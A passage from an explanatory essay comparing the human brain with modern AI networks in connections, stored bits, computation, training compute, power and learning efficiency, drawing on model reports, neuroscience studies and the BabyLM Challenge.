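Prices can still rule out some extremes. Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could run a version of GPT-4 with about 100 trillion parameters, roughly one per synapse, at 10 to 20 tokens a second for $3,000 per million output tokens. Guangming Online puts K3's price at a third of that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which suggests that Fable 5 costs about $45 per million output tokens. Fable 5 seems unlikely to be as large as Erdil's hypothetical network, because the cost of running such a network would have had to fall nearly 70-fold in under two years, even if Anthropic made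 no profit. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Such a small gap would also be surprising if the closed models were a hundred times larger, although the developers of open models may have learned from the closed models' output.

### The brain and the networks compared

The table below compares the brain estimates from the previous section with networks for which figures exist. No network has a published figure for every row.

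| Measure | Human brain | Artificial network | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10^14 to 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 (Kimi K3) | Brain, 36 to 360 times |
| Stored bits | 2.5 × 10^13 to 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^13 (Kimi K3) | Brain, 2 to 420 times |
| FLOP/s while running | About 10^15 (range 10^13 to 10^17) | 10^13 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Brain, about 100 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | About 10^24 in thirty years | 10^25 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Network, 10 and 500 times |
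| Power | 20 watts | About 500,000 watts to train A.X K2 | Network, 25,000 times |

**Stored bits.** Kimi trained K3 to work with 4-bit parameters, so its 2.8 × 10^12 parameters take up 1.1 × 10^13 bits, or 1.4 terabytes. The brain's range is wide because the low end assumes the lowest estimate of the number of synapses and 0.25 bits per synapse, while the high end assumes the highest estimate and 4.7 bits. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values, fewer than the 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and colleagues could distinguish in rats. Counting one parameter as one synapse is therefore reasonable, at least for storage.

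**Operations per second.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives V4 Pro 49 billion active parameters. At two operations for each, the calculation is:

- One token: 2 × 4.9 × 10^10 ≈ 10^11 FLOP
- 100 tokens a second: 10^11 × 100 = 10^13 FLOP/s

At the same speed, K3 would need about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A trillion-parameter network without sparse experts would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, much closer to Carlsmith's preferred figure for the brain. At the bottom of his range, 10^13 FLOP/s, a copy of V4 Pro would still match a brain's computation.

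Two operations per parameter is also a simplification. It leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates each token to earlier ones, which can account for most of the operations when the text is very long. The figure covers only one copy writing one answer. A data centre runs many copies at once, and together they may well perform more operations than a brain.

**Training compute.** Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, because backpropagation needs roughly twice as many as the prediction itself. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens:

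- V4 Pro: 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP
- A brain: 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about thirty years) = 10^24 FLOP

The highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's table is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch marks that estimate as speculative, but its figure for GPT-4, which it considers likely, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still 21 times the brain's total over thirty years. Epoch gives no figures for the leading closed models of 2026, some of which may have used more compute than Grok 4. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year.

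The estimate for the brain is less certain than those for the networks. If a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^26 FLOP in thirty years. GPT-4 and V4 Pro would then fall short of that total, and Grok 4 would exceed it only fivefold. The thirty-year total also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before it had any experience.

Today's networks have fewer connections than the brain and, on the middle estimate, each running copy does less computation per second, but training them takes more computation. This is possible because training isn't limited to the speed of one running copy. A single copy of V4 Pro reading 100 tokens a second would take about 10,000 years to get through 33 trillion tokens, but developers split the text among thousands of chips and finish in months. The extra training may make up for part of what the networks lack in size.

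**Power.** In the essay *Hostages* (2026), the mathematician Mordecki contrasts the brain's 20 watts with AI training runs that consume "megawatts over months". The Korean model A.X K2, with 688 billion parameters, is a fairly modest example. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). At roughly a kilowatt per chip, that is half a megawatt, and about 860 megawatt-hours in total. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years.

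Running a network takes less power than training it, but the power per copy is hard to estimate. Kimi recommends at least 64 chips for K3, which might draw 64 kilowatts but would serve many users at once. Much of the reason for using so many chips is memory. The V100, the older chip that Christiano compared with the brain, could in principle do ten times the arithmetic that one copy of V4 Pro needs, but it could hold only a small part of the network. According to Mint, Muse Spark Open can run on two linked desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them.

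### The argument that intelligence needs far more parameters

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, give a reason to think that networks of this size will not be enough. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and its neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, so the researchers think it reasonable to hypothesize that human-level intelligence may take 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. They are physicists and engineers proposing a new type of hardware, with parameters built permanently into a material such as glass, and this argument is one of their reasons for wanting to run much larger networks. They say they don't know whether AI will need networks that large.

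The lowest of the three numbers, 10^15 parameters, would be 10 per synapse, a modest allowance for biological complexity. 10^18 would be 10,000 per synapse, close to the 7,000 in Beniaguev and colleagues' imitation of a cortical neuron. 10^21 is much harder to justify, because it would be about 12 billion parameters per neuron, over a thousand times as many as in that imitation and nearly as many as DeepSeek V4 Flash uses to process a token.

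Even the lowest number depends on the undefended assumption that a network needs as many parameters as it would take to describe the brain. A description of the brain shows only how many parameters would be enough, as with the bricks in Carlsmith's bridge.

Networks with similar abilities can differ in size. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as the earlier V4 Pro, and uses only 8 or 16 billion at a time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that it performs on a par with V4 Pro before fine-tuning, including on knowledge of the world, and attributes this partly to better selection of training data. These are the developer's own tests, and they cover much less than general intelligence. The threefold difference in size is also much smaller than the 360-fold gap between K3 and 10^15 parameters. But the comparison does show that the number of parameters an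 ability requires depends on how the network was trained, so we can't determine that number by counting synapses.

Size still helps when the training is similar. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro on nearly the same amount of text, and *DeepSeek-V4* attributes Flash's weaker factual knowledge to its smaller size. Flash came close to Pro on reasoning tasks when it could write out more intermediate steps, but it did worse on the hardest tasks requiring many actions. This last gap is the best evidence here for the larger-network view, but it would support a threshold at 10^15 only if it persisted however well developers trained the smaller network.

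Wright and colleagues also argue that people will build much larger networks once the hardware allows it, since computer users have nearly always found a use for more memory. Erdil estimates, however, that after GPT-4 developers moved to smaller networks even though they could have run much larger ones. He guessed that for most customers, networks of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more computation to reason with, would be better value than one of 100 trillion. If so, the lack of brain-sized networks is mainly due to cost, and we can infer little from it about what such a network could do.

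Training a network of 10^15 parameters may be feasible. If it used 3% of them per token, as V4 Pro does, and trained on the same 33 trillion tokens, it would take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 12 times the estimate for Grok 4. At Epoch's growth rate, training compute would increase that much in less than two years. But a network that large might need far more text to make use of its size. Its parameters would fill 500 terabytes at 4 bits each, compared with 1.4 terabytes for K3. At 10^18 parameters, storage becomes the obstacle. Wright and colleagues calculate that such a network would fill 250 square metres of today's densest flash memory, and that reading it once at a terabit per second would take 90 days.

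## Why might a network do the same work with fewer connections?

A digital network can store one set of parameters and use it in many places, while a brain needs separate synapses in each place. This can reduce the number of connections by a factor of thousands in vision, but by much less in language. Chips are also faster than neurons, digital parameters are more reliable than synapses, and part of the brain does work that a thinking machine could skip.

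### Using the same weights everywhere

Hinton's edge detector needs only six parameters, one for each pixel it looks at. But an edge can appear anywhere in a picture. A brain can't move its synapses, so to detect the same edge at 50,000 places it needs 50,000 copies of the detector, each with its own six synapses. A computer can store one set of six numbers and apply it at every place. Engineers call this weight sharing, and a network that does it across an image is a convolutional network.

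*VGGNet* (2014) lists the layers of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The second layer takes in 64 channels, each a map of where one simple feature appears in the picture, and produces 64 new ones. It computes each value in a new channel from a patch of 3 × 3 positions in all 64 old ones, and repeats this at 224 × 224 positions.

- With shared weights: 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights
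- With separate weights at each position: 36,864 × 224 × 224 ≈ 1.85 billion weights

Without sharing, this one layer would have 13 times as many parameters as the whole network has now.

Sharing weights reduces storage but not the number of operations. The layer performs 1.85 billion multiplications per picture with or without sharing, because each position still requires 36,864 multiplications. In AlexNet, another image classifier, the first layer has 23,000 parameters but performs 73 million operations, according to a University of Michigan lecture by Johnson (2019). So a convolutional network can be much smaller than a brain in Hinton's sense without doing any less arithmetic.

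Nobody knows how a brain could do the same. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that many neurons would have to hold exactly the same weights, "a requirement with no empirical support". *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) repeats the objection and adds that no known mechanism carries weights from one synapse to a distant one.

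Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses without weight sharing. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, a convolutional network labelled 63.5% of the test photographs correctly, while a network with the same layout but separate weights at each position labelled 46.7% correctly. The researchers then added an occasional phase to the second network, loosely modelled on sleep, in which neurons that do the same job at different positions receive the same input and their weights drift towards the group's average. To save time, the program set the weights to the average directly. With this phase after every 2,560 images, the second network's accuracy rose to 59.3%.

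A brain might do something similar, but it would still need as many synapses. Averaging lets each copy of a detector benefit from what the others have learned, but it does not remove any copies. Neither does a simpler remedy, showing the network each image in several positions. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, found that networks without sharing could then match standard ones, and that their separate weights came to resemble one another. Pogodin and colleagues had less success with this method. On a set of small pictures, showing 16 shifted versions of each image cut the gap with standard networks from 7.4 percentage points to 3.3.

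The brain's copies aren't all waste, however. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) points out that vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze, the ground looks very different from the sky, and hands tend to appear in the lower half of the view. A detector adapted to its own part of the view may work better there than a shared one. The eyes also turn towards whatever is interesting, which partly substitutes for sharing because the synapses that serve the sharp centre of vision can process one object after another.

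Language models also share weights, since they apply the same parameters to the token at every position in the text. This gives them less of an advantage over a brain, because a listener hears words one at a time and can use the same language areas for each. Sharing also doesn't help much with storing facts. An edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture, but the parameters that store the capital of France don't help much to store the capital of Peru.

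### Fast chips can work in sequence

A chip can reuse weights so heavily because it is fast. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs at about a billion cycles a second. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, says the brain takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to get from perception to action. In 150 milliseconds, a neuron firing 200 times a second can send 30 pulses, while a chip goes through 150 million cycles. The brain has time for only a few dozen steps in a row, so it has to process the whole picture at once, with separate synapses for each part. The chip can work through the picture piece by piece, reusing the same weights, so for the VGG-16 layer it needs to store 74 kilobytes of weights (at 16 bits each) instead of 3.7 gigabytes.

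A whole network can be reused in the same way. The method in *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* enlarges a picture from 224 to 448 pixels a side, splits it into pieces and runs an existing vision network on each piece. This lets the network take in finer detail without new parameters. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and run one network many times, removing a little noise at each step. Language models can also run for longer to reason through a problem.

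But speed can replace connections only where different parts of a task can use the same weights. Running a network a thousand times won't supply a fact it never stored. The brain can also reuse its synapses, by sending signals around loops of neurons, but this takes time, so the chip's advantage is greatest on tasks the brain has to do too quickly for that.

### Exact weights and noisy synapses

A digital parameter gives the same result every time a program reads it, while some synapses pass on only one pulse in ten. The brain could compensate by using several synapses to carry the same signal. If *n* such synapses receive the same pulse, the typical error in their combined response is 3/√*n* of its average size, which is 300% for one synapse, 30% for 100 and 10% for 900. If the brain used 100 synapses to carry one signal, a network could replace them with a single parameter.

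The actual reduction in connections is probably far smaller. A neuron adds up thousands of inputs, so much of the noise cancels in the total even when every synapse carries a different signal. Some people live with only half a cortex, which suggests the brain has spare capacity, but not that its synapses duplicate one another a hundredfold.

Precision seems to matter less than reliability, since Kimi K3's 4-bit parameters are already slightly coarser than the synapses that Bartol and colleagues measured. A synapse may do more than a parameter in one respect. Millidge notes that it can change at two speeds, storing one thing briefly and another for the long term, and a network would need two adjustable numbers to do the same. He also considers that each neuron might have five adjustable settings of its own, which would add almost nothing to its thousand or more synapses.

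### Work that a thinking machine could skip

Removing the connections that serve movement, the senses and control of the body from the comparison does less to close the gap than one might expect. The cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the synapses. Millidge estimates that vision takes up about 30% of the cortex, hearing 7% and language 6%. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses and those outside the cerebellum are spread evenly over the cortex, the calculation is:

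- Without the cerebellum: 90 trillion
- Without the areas for vision and hearing as well: 90 × 0.63 ≈ 57 trillion

That is still 20 times K3's parameter count. Leaving out touch, smell and the planning of movement would lower the number further, but the areas for vision and hearing are among the largest. Basic control of the body takes up little room. The parts of the brainstem that keep an animal alive are small in the mouse, whose brain Millidge used as a guide to human proportions.

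So this accounts for a factor of about two out of at least 36. Even that may be too high, because general intelligence includes tasks such as reading a diagram or working out how to assemble a shelf, and people use their visual areas for these.

The language areas alone would have about 5 trillion synapses on the same assumptions, only twice as many as K3 has parameters. But a language model also stores facts and solves problems, and people rely on other parts of the brain for those tasks too.

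### Why are vision models so small?

The difference in size is most striking in sight and hearing. In his 2022 essay, Millidge estimated how many synapses the brain devotes to three abilities and compared those numbers with the sizes of networks of the time.

| Ability | Synapses (Millidge's estimate) | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 400 to 700 billion | PaLM, a Google language model | 540 billion |
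| Hearing | 700 billion to 1 trillion | Whisper, which transcribes speech | Under 2 billion |
| Vision | 3 to 5 trillion | Stable Diffusion | 890 million |

He judged PaLM to be roughly as good with language as people are, with roughly as many connections. Whisper transcribed speech nearly as well as people do, with several hundred times fewer connections, and Stable Diffusion had thousands of times fewer connections than the visual cortex. In 2023 he wrote that he still didn't understand why vision and speech models could be so small.

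By 2022 he put the visual cortex at about 100 billion parameters, "if not more". His figure from the year before was 30 to 50 times higher, and he didn't explain the difference. The 2022 figure may be too low, because it is based on 1,000 synapses per neuron, the bottom of the usual range. By Dettmers's figures, 30% of the cerebrum's synapses would be 33 to 96 trillion. If Stable Diffusion matches the visual cortex, the brain could be using about 100 to 100,000 times as many connections for the same work.

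Millidge considered weight sharing as one explanation. The brain has to repeat simple edge and line detectors across the whole field of view, which increases its synapse count. He doubted that this was the full explanation, because newer image models relied less on convolution and more on the transformer, the design behind language models. A commenter replied that vision transformers also share weights, but do so by cutting the picture into patches and processing each patch with the same weights, which Pogodin and colleagues confirm. The commenter added that the saving should differ between abilities. Sharing is very effective close to the raw senses, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere in a scene and a few rules about light and edges cover all of it. It is less effective for more abstract knowledge, and least effective for language.

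Another reader asked whether the same argument also applies to the visual cortex. The cortex has the same repetition to exploit, but the brain is too slow to exploit it by processing one patch after another, so the commenter's explanation depends on both sharing and speed. It fits Millidge's numbers well, with a large gap in vision and none in language.

The gap in language didn't last. Millidge observed that by 2024, language models with 7 billion parameters or fewer could outperform GPT-3, which has 175 billion. He now thought the older language models had been so large mainly because developers were bad at training small ones. He estimated that human-level vision and hearing take 1 to 10 billion parameters, and that language models with 70 billion could do most of what people can. He concluded that the brain might be "deeply inefficient in its parameter count", at least for the senses.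 He listed poor training data, biological limits on the brain's design and a worse learning rule as possible causes.

If he is right, sharing can't be the whole explanation, because it saves least in language. But his case depends on the networks doing the same job as the brain areas, and he judged that largely by impression. He also thought people were still much better at long-term planning and at learning continually from experience.

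### Do these models do everything the visual cortex does?

Stable Diffusion produces better pictures than most people can imagine, but the visual cortex's main job is, as one commenter put it, to turn an image into an understanding of the situation. Millidge himself listed things the brain handles that image generators don't, including moving scenes, input from two eyes and constant eye movements. He thought a model that could handle video might need to be 10 to 100 times larger. That would mean roughly 10 to 100 billion parameters, which would eliminate most of the gap on his 2023 figure for the visual cortex, but on his 2022 figure the cortex would still have at least 30 times as many connections.

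Even on the narrower task of recognising objects, vision models don't behave quite as people do. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 of them and tested whether they confused the same objects that people confuse. The match improved steadily with training compute, *C*, and the researchers fitted this formula to it:

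match = 1 − 1.4 × (*C* / 10^13)^−0.06

On this curve, a match of 0.8 would take about 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. This is a long extrapolation, and rounding in the exponent alone could change the result tenfold in either direction. The network wouldn't necessarily have to be enormous, because Gokce and Schrimpf recommend spending most of any extra compute on data to get the best overall match to brains and behaviour. By their formula, ten times the compute calls for five times as many images but only twice as many parameters. A poor match also isn't proof of poor vision, since a network could see better than people do while making different mistakes.

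### A compact model of one visual area

A 2026 study in *Nature* suggests that part of the visual cortex's work may be simpler than the size of earlier models implied. It concerns V4, an area midway along the brain's visual pathway whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours. The study's preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), describes recordings from V4 neurons in three macaque monkeys while the animals viewed a total of about 78,000 different images. The researchers then trained a network with 60 million parameters to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to a new image. The network accounted for 60% of the variation in the responses, compared with 45% for the best network trained only to recognise objects.

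To compress this network, the researchers first used it to predict responses to 12 million more images and trained a much smaller network to match those predictions. Then they removed filters (sets of shared weights) that contributed little, retraining as they went, until performance had dropped by 5%. The compact models had some 12,000 parameters each, about 5,000 times fewer than the original, and still accounted for 55% of the variation. The abstract of the published version, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, reports strong compression for two other visual areas. Human brain scans provide similar evidence. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, compressed networks predicted activity in some visual areas better than the full network did.

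Beniaguev and colleagues' model of a cortical neuron had about 9 million parameters, but it had to reproduce the cell's voltage every millisecond. Cowley's models only had to predict how many pulses a neuron would produce in a tenth of a second, averaged over repeated showings of the same picture. If vision depends mainly on such averages, much of the detail in the larger model is unnecessary for it.

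But seeing takes more than predicting neurons' activity. Each compact model covers just one neuron, and its 12,000 parameters are slightly more than the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses that neuron is likely to have, though they also have to stand in for everything between the eye and V4, which involves many other neurons. Separate models for a million neurons would need 12 billion parameters. A combined model could be much smaller, since the compact models have similar filters in their early layers. But it would only output a list of how active each neuron is, and something else would have to use that list to recognise that the picture shows a cat. A model's ability to see and its ability to predict neurons also don't always improve together. As Gokce and Schrimpf scaled up their vision models, the match with human behaviour kept improving, while the match with neurons levelled off at 0.48 out of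 1.

Cowley thinks AI systems could probably be smaller and simpler and still interpret visual input better than they do now, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026). Mitya Chklovskii, a group leader at the Flatiron Institute who wasn't involved in the study, says shrinking them won't be enough. A person can recognise a friend from many angles and in any setting, even with a suntan or a new haircut, but he says AI systems struggle with this. Haircuts may be a weak example, since phones already recognise owners who have had one, though the owner is close to the phone and facing it.

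The small V4 models also depended on the large one. When Cowley and colleagues trained a small network directly on the monkey recordings, it explained only 11% of the variation, because it fitted the quirks of the limited data instead of the general pattern. It reached 55% only after training on the large network's outputs for millions of extra images. Twelve thousand parameters were enough to model a V4 neuron, but finding the right values for them took a network 5,000 times larger.

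## Do networks learn more efficiently than brains?

Networks seem to hold more knowledge per connection than brains do, but people learn far more from each word. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words. According to Mordecki, a person encounters between 100 million and a billion words by adulthood, so the network trained on at least 25,000 times as much text. Hinton's claim that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections concerns only knowledge per connection, and a network could be ahead on that while learning less from each word.

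### Backpropagation with two weights

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to a network's error. For example, in a network of two units in a row, the first multiplies its input by weight A and passes the result to the second, which multiplies it by weight B to give the output. Suppose the input is 1, A is 0.5, B is 2, and the right answer is 2.

1. **Run the network forward.** The first unit gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.
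2. **Find the error.** The output minus the right answer is 1 − 2 = −1, so the output is too low.
3. **Work out B's share.** B multiplies 0.5, so a small increase in B raises the output by half as much. B's share is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
4. **Go back to A.** The second unit doubles whatever it receives, so a small increase in A raises the output by twice as much. A's share is −1 × 2 = −2.
5. **Change both weights.** Each moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With steps of a tenth of each share, A rises to 0.7 and B to 2.05.

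The output is now 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the error has fallen from 1 to 0.565. A large network can have a trillion weights adjusted in the same way. One pass backwards through the layers gives the right change for all of them, whereas testing each weight separately would take a trillion runs.

### Why the brain probably does something else

Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does exactly this, mainly because of step 4. The change to A depends on the value of B. A computer can look B up, but in a brain B would be the strength of a synapse further along the pathway, and there is no known way for that information to reach the earlier synapse. Pulses normally travel along an axon in only one direction. A second set of connections could carry the error back, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections and keep matching as both changed. The brain would also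 have to keep a record of what each neuron did on the way forward until the error arrived, while new sights and sounds kept coming in.

These objections are strong against an exact copy of backpropagation and weaker against an approximation of it. Testing the idea in a living brain is hard. *The successes of AI algorithms are inspiring new theories of how brains* (2024) describes how Aran Nayebi and colleagues at Stanford tried to develop a test. They trained over a thousand artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules, and recorded how the units and connections changed. A second program could then use recordings of a couple of hundred units to identify a network's learning rule. A real brain would be harder, since its rule may not be among the four.

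Hinton thinks backpropagation may be better than the brain's learning rule because he spent years looking for rules that a brain could use, and backpropagation did much better than the ones he found as networks grew, though they worked in small networks. This is evidence only about the rules people have invented, and the brain's rule could be better than any of them.

A more recent experiment suggests that such a rule might be good at learning recognisable visual features from relatively few images. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) trained a vision network one layer at a time, without labels and without sending errors back. Each layer kept the patterns that varied most across its input images. After training on 10,000 images, the researchers tested whether people could recognise what the units in the last layer responded to. Volunteers saw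 a group of pictures that strongly activated a unit (or barely did) and chose which of two other groups matched it. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network of the same design and 96% for a conventional network trained on a million labelled images.

Passi and colleagues then added ordinary training with labels and used the network to predict human brain scans. With 1,000 images, the combination predicted the scans better than ordinary training alone. With 10,000 images, the two did about equally well. These results fit the idea that simple local rules help most when experience is scarce, but one study of vision can't settle the question, and this network had edge detectors built in from the start.

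### Many connections and little experience

Hinton attributes the two efficiencies to the brain having many connections but little experience, and a language model having few connections but a huge amount of text. The brain can use connections inefficiently if that helps it learn from a single event, which matters because an animal that needed a thousand encounters with a snake to learn from them would die first.

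A person encounters far fewer words per synapse than V4 Pro does per parameter. Someone with 10^14 synapses who has encountered a billion words has 100,000 synapses per word. The language areas alone, with roughly 5 trillion synapses by the previous section's estimate, have 5,000 per word. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on about 16 words per parameter.

If this explanation is right, backpropagation may be better than the brain's learning rule at the problem a chatbot faces, but worse at the problem a brain faces. A fair comparison would test both rules on the same problem. No person could take in 25 trillion words, but several groups have trained networks on about as many words as a child encounters.

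### What copies can share

Digital networks also have the advantage that thousands of identical copies can read different parts of the training text and pool what they learn. Each copy uses backpropagation to calculate how much to change each weight based on the text it read. The copies then average these changes, and every copy applies the average. If one copy calculates that a weight should rise by 0.2 and another that it should fall by 0.1, both raise it by 0.05. The copies stay identical, and each learns from the text the others read.

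This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have matching synapses, so people have to put what they know into words. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. He has put a spoken sentence at roughly 100 bits. If a sentence takes five seconds and an exchange between copies takes ten (both assumptions chosen for illustration), the rates are:

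- Speech: 100 bits / 5 seconds = 20 bits per second
- Copies: 10^12 bits / 10 seconds = 10^11 bits per second

The copies would be 5 billion times as fast. Hinton's own ratios are lower, because he sometimes counts a billion bits per exchange instead of a trillion, and the ratio in the University of Bristol abstract is only "millions of times". At ten words per sentence, all the words a person encounters by adulthood come to at most 10 billion bits, so one exchange of a trillion bits would contain at least a hundred times as much.

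These ratios exaggerate the advantage, because many of the bits the copies exchange teach them little. Each copy sends a number for every weight, even those its text barely affected, and much of what it sends duplicates what the other copies send. A spoken sentence carries few bits, but the speaker has chosen what to say, so a sentence as short as "The bridge is closed" can save the listener a two-hour trip.

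Averaging also doesn't make the network learn more from each word. A thousand copies that each read a page and average the results end up where one copy would after reading the thousand pages as a single batch. Splitting the reading among copies lets developers get through 25 trillion words in months, but it doesn't reduce the number of words the network needs.

### Training on a child's share of text

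Children need much less than the billion words at the top of Mordecki's range. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate that they hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* *syntax learning*, cite evidence that children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. (Five years at the first estimate would give only 10 to 35 million.)

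The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what networks can learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. Its two standard tracks allow up to 100 million or 10 million words of training text (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winners of the first round did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on far more text.

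The most common test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual people score close to 90%. The best network that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and only slightly more, 86%, after training on 100 million.

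So a small network can get close to human performance on this test with a child's amount of text, but it had help that a child doesn't get. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a larger language model. Networks in the competition also usually go through their text several times, while a child hears most sentences once.

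Networks do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most revealing. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who used the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not favour the main-clause rule. In another study, GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, scored 65% on a set of such constructions after training on 10 million words, and it barely beat chance at forming questions even after 50 million.

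The 2025 round brought little progress in the larger track. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 of a GPT-BERT version that the organisers had trained for comparison. Some networks in the competition came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all scored below both Llama and people on broader language-understanding tasks.

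Charpentier and colleagues also considered testing the networks by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, but found that this doesn't work reliably with so little training. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism for learning from a prompt appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This ability matters more for general intelligence than a few points on BLiMP, because a language model relies on it to pick up unfamiliar tasks once training is finished.

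The 2026 results are just as uneven. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of the top entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. An automated research system that they built produced the leading entry. The ten scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP and 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored only 17% to 29% at tracking where objects were after someone moved them. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% in May. These scores aren't strictly comparable with GPT-BERT's 86%, partly because the organisers have limited repetition since 2025, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing quickly.

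However, BabyLM doesn't quite test backpropagation under the same conditions as the brain. The organisers' GPT-BERT for the larger track has 120 million parameters, or about one per word of training text, while the brain has at least 100,000 synapses for each word it learns from. The competition is therefore evidence of what a small network can learn from little text, but much weaker evidence of what a huge one would learn.

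### Getting more out of the same text

When a network is made larger without being given more text, it usually starts to memorise its examples and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for ways to prevent this, assuming that developers will run short of text long before they run short of computing power.

They first strengthened weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. They then trained several networks independently on the same text and combined their predictions, which cancels some of each network's individual mistakes. Together with larger networks and repeated passes through the text, these changes reached an accuracy with 200 million tokens that would otherwise have required 5.17 times as much data.

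The saving is small compared with the gap. If it held at V4 Pro's scale, the model's 25 trillion training words would fall to about 5 trillion, still 5,000 times as many as the best-read person encounters. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist at larger scales, but they ran their experiments at a far smaller scale than V4 Pro's.

They achieved this by using many more connections on the same text, which is a step towards the brain's side of Hinton's comparison. They then trained a single network, one-eighth the size of the combined set of networks, to imitate the set's predictions, and it kept 83% of the benefit of combining. Cowley's compact models of visual neurons also depended on a large network to find what a small one could then represent. Some of the brain's synapses may be there to make learning fast, in which case a network that had already learned could do without them.

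### Does evolution count as training?

One objection to comparing networks with children is that children don't start from nothing. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* attributes animals' ease of learning to 500 million years of evolution, which tried countless designs and kept those that worked. On this view, comparing a network's whole training with one childhood is misleading because it leaves out the evolution that shaped how the child learns.

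But a child can inherit little of that training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

- Genome: 3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes
- Synapses, at the lowest estimate: 10^14 × 0.25 = 2.5 × 10^13 bits, or about 3 terabytes

The brain's synapses hold at least 4,000 times as much information as the genome, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. So evolution can't have set the strength of each synapse the way training sets each weight of a language model. Apart from any initial randomness, most of what an adult's synapses store must come from that person's own life. Knowledge of chemistry or the capital of France also can't have come from evolution.

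But 750 megabytes is plenty for a good learning rule, a layout for the brain, and some instincts. The Transmitter describes the genome as a "genomic bottleneck" through which animals inherit evolution's solutions, and suggests that imitating it could let artificial networks learn from far less data. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children are born with constraints on possible grammars, because the speech they hear is compatible with too many. A few such constraints would take almost no room in the genome, and could explain why children form questions correctly and BabyLM networks don't. Bazin and colleagues caution that the networks' failures don't prove that children are born with these constraints.

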